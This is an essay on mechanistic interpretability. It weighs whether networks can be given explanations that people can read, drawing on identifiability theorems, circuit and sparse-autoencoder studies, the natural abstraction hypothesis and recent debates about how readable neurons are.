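Suppose some process turns z into pictures. A second process could start from f(z), undo f, and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. The numbers in f(z) are a thorough mixture of the numbers in z. The pictures alone cannot determine which process made them, so a representation learned only from the pictures must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two. Collecting more pictures does not help, because both processes produce the same distribution.

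The Gaussian case is easy to check by hand. Let z₁ be a cup's size and z₂ its brightness, each measured from the average, and let both be independent standard Gaussians, which means that they follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard Gaussians as well. A plot of many cups is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

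However, each new coordinate now mixes size and brightness. A cup one unit larger and one unit brighter than average has u = (1.41, 0), while a cup one unit larger and one unit darker has u = (0, −1.41). Enlarging a cup by one unit without changing its brightness raises u₁ by 0.71 and lowers u₂ by 0.71. No information is lost, since z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. The new description is as accurate and compact as the old one, but a person who thinks in terms of size and brightness would find it hard to use.

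### Assumptions that restore identifiability

The round cloud is a special case. If size and brightness instead take every value between −1 and 1 with equal probability, the cloud is a square, and rotating it produces a diamond. At the corner of the diamond where u₁ reaches 1.41, u₂ must be 0, so the rotated numbers are no longer independent. Independent component analysis can therefore find the original axes by looking for independent ones, and it is guaranteed to work for non-Gaussian factors as long as the mixing is linear.

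The guarantee does not generally hold when the mixing is nonlinear. One can transform each uniformly distributed factor into a Gaussian, rotate the Gaussians together, and transform the results back into independent, uniformly distributed factors. The theorem therefore also holds for non-Gaussian factors.

Sparsity can also single out the original axes. Suppose that nearly every cup is exactly average in either size or brightness, so the cloud forms a cross. A cup at (2, 0) has one nonzero number in the original description and two, (1.41, −1.41), in the rotated one, so a preference for few nonzero numbers selects size and brightness. SAEs depend on the same preference.

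Labels can identify the factors even when the data doesn't have a convenient shape. If a person knows that two photographs differ only in the size of the cup, the difference between their rotated descriptions, (0.71, −0.71) per unit of size, points along the size axis. In this toy case, one pair is enough to recover both factors, given that their axes are perpendicular. Locatello and colleagues recommend this kind of weak supervision, along with using the order of events in time and learning through interaction.

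A person has to assume that factors are sparse, assume that mixing is linear, or decide that size deserves a label, because the pictures alone do not settle these questions. Some of these choices take more knowledge than others. Assuming sparsity takes no knowledge of cups. Researchers who assume it are in roughly the same position as those who built convolution into vision networks, a choice Sutton accepted.

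Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the assumptions built into existing methods avoided the problem in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with six settings per method and 50 random seeds, and scored them against the true factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

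Computation produced some good models, but the researchers found no reliable way to recognise them without human labels. When they used labels to pick the best settings and applied those settings to the same data with a new seed, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. When they applied the settings to randomly chosen data and a randomly chosen measure, the figure was 54.9%, barely better than chance.

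### Many circuits for one small network

An interpretability researcher can do more than a learner that only looks at pictures, because anyone with a network's weights can change any number in the network and run it again. These interventions might single out one explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to try nearly every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms build XOR from simpler logic, including "either one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first." An explanation of the network should identify the algorithm and the neurons that carry out its steps.

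The researchers first looked for circuits, the parts of a network that compute its answers. They listed every possible circuit and kept the 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. To interpret each circuit, they then listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

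Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions. They ran the network on one input, replaced part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly on this test, in a total of 159 different ways.

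As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest or sparsest explanations still left more than one.

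These totals overstate how confused a reader would be. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a reader who wants to know what the network computes may not care where it does so. But the two algorithms that both passed do conflict. The problem may be less severe in networks that perform more tasks. When the researchers trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. Language models do far more with their neurons, but Méloux and colleagues point out that no one has yet shown that the ambiguity disappears in large models.

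All the explanations in these experiments consist of logic gates, which people chose and can read. The experiments show that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests even when every candidate is readable, but they don't show that networks use concepts foreign to people. This helps human understanding in one respect, because a researcher can choose the clearest explanation that passes without doing any worse on the tests. The researcher has to supply that preference, though, because the tests don't favor clarity.

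Having a unique explanation may also matter less than it seems. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but predict the same results. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept either of two explanations that predict the same results, but someone who wants to know which route a model took to an answer would need to know which explanation is correct.

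### Mappings without restrictions

The number of explanations that fit also depends on how freely a researcher may translate activations into an algorithm's steps. Most work allows only linear translations, which amount to rotating activation space and reading off directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, and under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that performs the task.

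The assumptions are fairly mild. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text. Each layer keeps all the information about the input and, for any given output, has some activation that would lead to it. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and gives the right answers.

The theorem holds because the mapping can make the algorithm fit the network by doing the algorithm's computation itself. If an activation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough mapping can recover that input, work out what the algorithm would do next, and find an activation that makes the network produce the matching answer.

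Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and then says that one gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, this algorithm passed interchange interventions almost perfectly in untrained models with random weights. Linear mappings scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability.

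A method that finds an algorithm in a random network does not explain the network, so some limit on the mapping between network and algorithm is necessary. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set it. Researchers who require the mapping to be linear assume that networks store information as directions in activation space, which is often reasonable but not always true.

However, a computer can at least require explanations to generalise. The learned mappings failed on test sentences with names that were not in their training data, so this requirement would rule out some empty matches without appealing to human concepts. It is only a partial remedy, because the mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names. An activation oracle or any other trained interpreter is also a flexible mapping. Whether its reports accurately describe the model is a further problem, related to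 what researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

SAEs combine a linear mapping with a preference for sparsity. If these two assumptions were enough, SAEs trained on the same activations would learn much the same dictionary.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items. They copied items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some items improved reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, the 1,536-item dictionary had an item for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-item one had nothing similar. Other items made reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information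 in another form.

The items in large dictionaries could also be divided. The researchers trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 items, and it split an item for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany, famous people and words that start with a capital E. The split was rough, since the second SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

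Leask and colleagues trace the divisible items to the preference for sparsity. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six items can describe every object with two active items, one for the colour and one for the shape. A dictionary with nine items can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active item per object. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, although most people would say that colour and shape are the more basic concepts. Researchers chose the sparsity assumption partly as a stand-in for readability, but it can favour concepts other than the ones people would choose. Leask and colleagues call the size of the dictionary a subjective choice and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

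Even when the dictionary size is fixed, the items an SAE learns depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed that sets the starting weights. They paired items from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the directions were close enough. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 items shared 42% of them in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and two of about 131,000 items shared 30% in Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's items had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched items had clear descriptions, so a readable item may not appear in another run.

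Using more computation had mixed effects. Longer training made the dictionaries agree more, but larger dictionaries agreed less. SAEs trained with a penalty on the total strength of active items were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of items active. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that researchers should report how stable an SAE's features are across seeds, along with its reconstruction error.

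Disagreement between seeds is weaker evidence for the exemption claim than the theorem is. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training problem having many local optima, which are solutions that no small change would improve. One solution might still be the best, and training might fail to find it.

A later study suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 items. On average, an item reappeared in roughly 75% of the other runs. This rate is much higher than the one Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test for a match was looser. Most items reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable items damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many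 unstable ones. The unstable items were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

The unstable directions differed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space. As with the round cloud of cups, every run finds the cloud, and the seed determines where the axes go. The researchers reproduced the effect in artificial data with known factors, where SAEs recovered the right region but not the individual factors.

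These findings weaken the exemption claim, because the part of a dictionary that matters most to the model is largely reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the items that recurred across runs, and these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries, so more computation did produce more agreement here. The stable items also tended to be easier to describe, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores in an automated test. But a stable dictionary can still divide things up in an unhelpful way. For example, every run might produce a single item for "blue square" instead of separate items for "blue" and "square".

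### The person who receives the explanation

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) argues that even if better methods recovered the one true set of factors behind the data, people might be unable to understand it. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people know nothing about. People talk about its redness instead because redness is useful to them. Concepts also differ between people. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would mean nothing to the patient.

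Marconato and colleagues therefore define interpretability relative to a particular person. They call a representation aligned if that person can carry the names of familiar concepts over to it without changing what the names mean. (This is a narrower sense of "alignment" than the usual one in AI safety.) They imagine a person with one knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables. In the simplest setting, where the person can change each concept without affecting the others, alignment has two conditions:

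1. Each variable responds to only one knob.
2. Turning the knob up always moves the variable in the same direction, on average.

In symbols, Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hₖ, Nⱼ), where Mⱼ is the machine's variable, Hₖ is the one human concept it depends on, and Nⱼ is random noise. On average, μⱼ either steadily rises or steadily falls as Hₖ increases.

The first condition is disentanglement. The second rules out cases such as a variable that depends only on a cup's size but assigns values to sizes in a scrambled order. That variable is perfectly disentangled, but a person watching the display would struggle to work out what it meant. So even a method that got around Locatello's theorem might not produce an explanation that people can follow.

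*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) also defines interpretability relative to a user. It compares two ways of getting from an input to an answer in human terms. The first is to run the function and translate its output, and the second is to translate the input and let the user reason from there. The function is interpretable to that user if both methods always give the same answer. In principle, any function can meet this definition, given a suitable translation and a suitable user.

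In their example, a variable records whether a picture shows the numeral one. The English label "one" and the Latin label "unum" are equally true of the variable, and no fact about the network favours either. The exemption claim is plainly correct here, since the right label depends on who will read it. But anyone with a Latin dictionary can easily translate the label, without analysing the network again.

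### Two kinds of missing information

The evidence for the weak exemption claim is strong. Without labels or suitable assumptions, a learner is not guaranteed to find even the factors behind its data, and people's concepts may differ from those factors. This does not establish the strong claim, that people must do the analysis by hand, because Locatello's theorem concerns learning without human data or assumptions. Trained interpreters can have both, just as image classifiers had labelled photographs.

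Even with full labels, other information can leak into a learned concept. Marconato and colleagues describe a test in which researchers trained a network to identify the shape and size of simple figures, using full labels for both and keeping the figures in the centre of the image. When the figures later moved towards the corners, a classifier could partly predict their position from the network's outputs for shape and size. But a computer can detect such leaks by varying the position and checking those outputs, so they are no reason to give up on learning.

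The experiments on circuits and dictionaries show that information about the network is also missing. We can know that a reader prefers logic gates and still not know which of two algorithms the XOR network runs. Hand-built analysis has this problem as much as any trained system does, and better tests would help both. A researcher who spends a month finding and carefully interpreting one circuit in that network has one of 45,543 accounts that pass the same tests, and no evidence that it is the right one.

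### The comparison with machine translation

Machine translation is a closer parallel to interpretability than chess is, because a translation fails if its readers cannot understand it. For decades, linguists wrote dictionaries and grammatical rules for translation programs. Around 1990, researchers at IBM trained statistical models on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Statistical systems displaced rule-based ones, and neural networks later displaced the statistical systems. Google Translate began switching to neural networks in 2016.

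A linguist in 1985 could have made a version of the exemption argument. Nothing in a French sentence determines how English speakers talk, so a computer with only French text could never produce good English, however fast it was. That is true and supports the weak claim, but it did not mean that linguists had to keep writing the rules. Translation systems learned from human-written text what English readers expect. People contributed far more than before, in the form of millions of translated sentences, but they no longer had to analyze the grammar.

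A defender of the strong claim can answer that translation had example pairs, which parliaments and publishers had already produced for their own purposes and any bilingual reader could judge. Interpretability lacks such examples, and paying people to write them would not be enough, because they would not know what to write. Méloux and colleagues could not say which explanation belonged in the training set, even for a network with six hidden neurons. Locatello and colleagues warn that adequate labels may not exist for data that people find harder to interpret than images, and activations are surely harder. Some of what a network represents may not have a name in any human language.

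This is the best argument on the defender's side, but it is not enough to establish the strong claim. Training does not require a unique correct answer. A French sentence has many good English translations, and a system can learn from whichever one the translator wrote. An interpreter could likewise learn from any of several accurate explanations, as long as something filters out the false ones.

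Sentence pairs have also become less essential. In 2017 and 2018, researchers trained translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, partly by having them recover a sentence after translating it into the other language and back. These systems translated less accurately than those trained on pairs, especially between languages that have little in common. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder depends on a similar round trip, from an activation to text and back. The parallel is imperfect because activations, unlike the text in the two languages, were not written by people about a world they share.

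Trustworthy examples are therefore scarce, which leaves people with a lot of work. They can build networks in which they already know part of the answer, as researchers did when they trained models to keep a secret word, and use these networks to teach and test interpreters. This takes skill and may not be enough for concepts that nobody thought to plant, but it does not require a person to take apart each new network by hand.

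## The claim that networks already use concepts people share

People would have far less to supply if networks already divided up the world roughly as people do. Some researchers expect this because networks and people learn about the same world, and some concepts fit that world better than others, so any capable learner should arrive at similar ones. If they are right, the exemption claim fails at its fourth premise, because training a network to predict well would produce human concepts, or similar ones, even though the training score takes no account of human readers.

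### Concepts that the world favours

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Wentworth holds that in most physical systems, whatever matters at a distance fits into a short summary. To predict how a car will affect the traffic behind it, for example, someone needs its position, speed and size, and can ignore nearly everything about its atoms. The hypothesis is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of other learners would come to use them too.

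Wentworth and David Lorell later made the idea more precise by defining a natural latent. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe but uses to explain its observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: given Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, at least approximately, and so is X₂ alone.

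A bent coin with an unknown chance of landing heads is flipped 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 results and X₂ is the other 500. The coin's bias meets both conditions, because someone who knows it learns nothing about X₂ from seeing X₁, and either half reveals it to within about two percentage points. Two other candidates each fail one condition. The bias together with the result of the first flip satisfies mediation, but nobody can recover that flip from X₂. Whether the coin favours heads is usually easy to recover from either half, but it fails mediation, because someone who knows only that the coin favours heads would still expect more heads in X₂ after seeing 90% heads in X₁.

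Natural latents matter here because two learners who use them can translate between their explanations. Suppose the learners make the same predictions about the flips, but one explains them with a natural latent Λ and the other with a natural latent Λ′. X₁ and X₂ each reveal Λ. If Λ′ left any doubt about Λ, seeing X₁ would remove it and so provide new information about X₂, which mediation rules out. Λ′ therefore determines Λ, and by the same argument Λ determines Λ′, so each latent is a relabelling of the other. Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version, in which small violations of the conditions cause only limited errors in translation.

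This only partly gets around the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Two photographs of the same cup in the same light share both the cup's size and its brightness, so the pair (size, brightness) is a natural latent. The rotated pair (u₁, u₂) is also a natural latent, since each pair determines the other. The result therefore guarantees that two learners hold the same information, but not that they use the same axes. Separating the axes takes more varied observations. Photographs of one cup in rooms with unrelated lighting share its size but not its brightness, so the natural latent is size alone. A learner that can follow a cup from room to room gets such photographs without anyone labelling them, which is one reason to think that the world supplies some of the information that the learner in the theorem lacks.

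The mathematics doesn't show that real networks use natural latents, or that human words refer to them. Those parts of the hypothesis need evidence.

### Extracting an explanation and reading it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also starts from structure in the world. Natural laws make the world compressible, and data sampled from the world inherits that structure. A network can do well on unseen data only to the extent that it has captured this structure. Its internal steps therefore amount to an explanation of its outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ur-explanation.

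They use this idea to define a strict kind of faithfulness. An account of a network is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. Matching outputs are not enough. For example, one program might add two numbers by counting upwards, and another by looking up the answer in a stored table. Both give the same sums, but a description of the first would be unfaithful to the second.

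The definition gives interpretability a target, so an explanation can be wrong even when it predicts well, but the target can still be hard to identify. All 45,543 interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for their XOR network were consistent with its neurons' activations.

An explanation can also exist without people being able to follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves observe that a zip file compresses data without obviously helping anyone understand it, and that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. They therefore add a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms networks learn in order to generalise. They offer this as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it. Someone who doubts the conjecture can accept everything else they say and still hold the exemption claim.

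Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, is more optimistic. Ruthenis agrees that analysing networks by hand takes more human labour as they grow, and proposes automating every step before a person reads the result. Ruthenis thinks large language models have already learned an approximately well-structured model of the world, and that a general method could translate that structure into something like a computer program. The additional computation for the translation would stay roughly flat as models grew. People would still have to read parts of the program, but if it were divided into clearly separate modules, a reader who understood the overall layout could go straight to the relevant one.

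One objection is that building such a translator would take more skilled labour than anyone could provide until AI could do nearly all AI research itself. This objection has weakened since agents began writing neuron descriptions in bulk. The assumption about modules is harder to defend. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single fact is not stored in one place. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, which suggests that a reader could understand the pieces after finding them. Researchers can measure whether the effort of finding and combining the pieces stays constant as models grow, and some recent work on neurons is relevant.

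### Agreement between models

If the world favours certain concepts, networks trained separately should become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), even for networks that learn from different kinds of data. They expect it partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are also more likely to find one that works for many tasks, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

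They compared image models with language models by using pictures that came with captions. Suppose one picture shows a beach. Among the image model's activations for all the other pictures, the ten closest to the beach are its neighbours. The language model reads only the captions, and its activations give the beach caption ten neighbours as well. If three of the ten are the same items in both models, the beach scores 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all n items:

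(1/n) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models. Better language models agreed more closely with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. With a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01, so chance does not explain the agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a genuine difference.

Other measures compare the whole pattern of distances among items instead of lists of neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores by itself. In a very wide network, unrelated inputs tend to be about equally far apart, so two such networks can have similar patterns of distances without having learned anything in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that captions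 no longer matched their pictures, and checking how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Most of the convergence on these measures then disappeared. Models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. A more basic limitation for the exemption claim is that agreement about neighbours can't show that models use the same concepts. Rotating the round cloud of cups changes none of the distances between cups, so every cup keeps the same neighbours. Two models could therefore score a perfect 1 even if one used size and brightness and the other used mixtures of size and brightness. Agreement about neighbours does show that models group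 things similarly, which is evidence for a good part of Wentworth's hypothesis.

The models' agreement might also reflect the people who produced their training data, rather than the structure of the world. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. If models converge because they all learn from people, we could infer little from their agreement about subjects on which people have produced no data.

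### Reading the neurons directly

The problem of rotated axes may not apply to neurons. A network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would change what the network computes. Training can therefore favor some axes over others, though people won't necessarily find those axes readable.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* with Olah, published an essay arguing, as a working hypothesis, that neural networks are mostly readable. The essay withdraws the two best-known examples of tangled neurons in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* had described the network spreading a car feature across dog neurons and recovering it later, but Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. The neuron that fired for both cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's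 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and to weak tools for looking at neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that all of them were broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars.

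The evidence for legibility in these image models is largely Cammarata's judgement after many months of studying neurons and circuits. For the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay gives estimates from preliminary audits, which count each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because the two can do different things. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

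Several choices affect the 90% figure. A neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so the number of jobs it appears to have depends on the weakest activation the auditor counts. The auditor must also decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as the same thing. The tool also made mistakes. It used only the text before each word, so it missed that many of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated" firings came when the next word was "boat". In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, at least among their strong activations. Cammarata warns against relying on any single score. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure, but the models, the tools and the standard for a single job have all changed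 since then.

The most important of these choices is what counts as one job. Cammarata says that most neurons that still look tangled have grown by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it detects in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who follows the neuron through training can see why each step made sense, but nobody has a single concept that covers both a pair of letters and home repairs. The example is better evidence that people can understand what networks learn than that networks already share people's concepts.

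### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later ones used its output. They then grouped its firings by the role they played, putting less weight on whether the firings looked alike. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some really did have several. Most of the influence came from very strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

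The researchers then tested the written descriptions. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test for a neuron about Colorado, because random text seldom mentions Colorado. A harder test was to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each word. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with simulated ones. This repaired 73% as much damage as the best possible replacement would have. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

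Other teams have obtained compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. This matters because researchers turned to SAEs believing that neurons were unusable, yet the dictionary an SAE learns changes with the random seed, while a trained network has only one set of neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that what a neuron adds to the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

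These results concern only a transformer's neurons, which sit in blocks called MLPs. The MLPs read from and add to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, because the residual stream has a greater need for compression. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons even though features remain mixed together in the residual stream, which is what activation oracles and many SAEs read.

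### From neurons to behaviour

Several critics grant that neurons may be easier to describe than researchers had thought but deny that this explains what models do. According to Newsroom America, Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the hard problems just as hard. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

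Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. An engineer might correctly label every neuron that fires when a model refuses a medical question and still not know why those neurons together produce a refusal. Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how large those combinations are. Taking the 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues had measured as the limit, inneratom-ai tested how many neurons each of 23 models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, had to keep on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest version has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed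 for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of standard models, by between 1.4 and 6 times.

This poses a difficulty for Ruthenis's argument. Even if a machine could effortlessly label every neuron correctly, a complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles one token would still list about twenty times as many neurons as an account of the smallest. Readers could follow the longer account if the neurons fell into a few groups with clear functions, and larger models may well have more such structure. But labels for single neurons don't identify the groups, and finding them is the part of the work that Ruthenis hopes to automate.

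testingthewaters asks for a different kind of evidence. People want interpretability partly so that they can anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen before, so a good explanation should predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. A simple test would be whether the explanation tells a reader more than the prompt does. Descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail on jailbreaks, on nonsense, or on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

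Neurons can already be useful without new training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a person who supplies a concept and some examples of it can still often do better than the network's own units.

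### When strangers judge the neurons

The largest test with human readers gives less reason for hope about scale than Cammarata does. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), participants saw images that strongly activated one unit of a network and images that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly, so they could guess correctly half the time. The researchers collected more than 120,000 responses on 767 units in nine models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest seemed to be harder. Larger models and models trained on more data were no easier to interpret.

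GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network whose last layer Cammarata found almost unreadable until its architecture changed. Architecture is therefore an obvious possible cause of the disagreement, but it cannot easily explain it alone, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared several architectures and training schemes and found no improvement from either. Cammarata's particular changes may have been better than those in the models they tested. The improvement may also have been greatest in the last layers, in which case averaging over about 85 units per model from different layers would partly hide it.

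The measuring tools differ more. The participants' task measures whether people can recognise what activates a unit, while Cammarata asks whether the unit does one coherent thing. A neuron might respond to cat faces and to the fronts of cars for no common reason. The example images would show both, so a participant who then saw a new cat face beside an unrelated picture would choose correctly, and the neuron would pass despite responding to two unrelated things. InceptionV1 could therefore do well on recognition and badly on coherence, which would leave later models little room to improve on the participants' test.

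The participants are better evidence than Cammarata for a claim about human readers in general, because they had no stake in the result and all performed the same task on every model. Cammarata has studied neurons for years and can see a pattern that a newcomer would miss, or perhaps one that isn't there. Giving new readers the participants' task on Cammarata's networks, at several sizes, would help settle the matter. So would asking those readers to describe each unit in words and then use the descriptions to predict new activations.

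### Whether larger models think more like people

A network can be easy to interpret without making the judgements a person would make, so human likeness has to be tested separately, and the results depend heavily on the test. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2023), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested image models on questions in which people had picked the odd one out of three objects. Model size and architecture made essentially no difference to how well the models matched people's choices, while training data and objective mattered much more. In *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2022), Fel and colleagues compared the parts of an image that people and 84 networks rely on, and found that the more accurate networks had become less like people in this respect.

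Other measures point the other way. Geirhos and colleagues reported in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021) that networks trained on far more images made mistakes more like people's, although a substantial gap remained. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel and colleagues compared image models with recordings of human brain activity. Because they trained the models themselves, they could vary model size, amount of training and type of image separately. All three affected how closely the models resembled the brain, and the largest models trained on the most human-centred images resembled it most.

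The importance of the images in that study suggests that networks come to resemble people partly by being shown what people see, and not only by becoming better learners. Muttenthaler and colleagues found something similar when they used human choices to fit a linear transformation of a network's activations, which made the network agree better with people even on other sets of judgements. Much of the information was evidently in the network already, but human data was needed to weight it as people do. This fits the weak exemption claim quite well, but it doesn't support the view that people must analyse the network by hand.

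### Concepts beyond human knowledge

Nearly all of this evidence concerns things people already know, such as cups, cars and ordinary text. The argument from natural latents is also weaker where a model predicts better than people do, because it requires two learners to make the same predictions about the same observations. If a network predicts a material's behaviour far better than any physicist, it may rely on a variable that matches none of the physicist's concepts.

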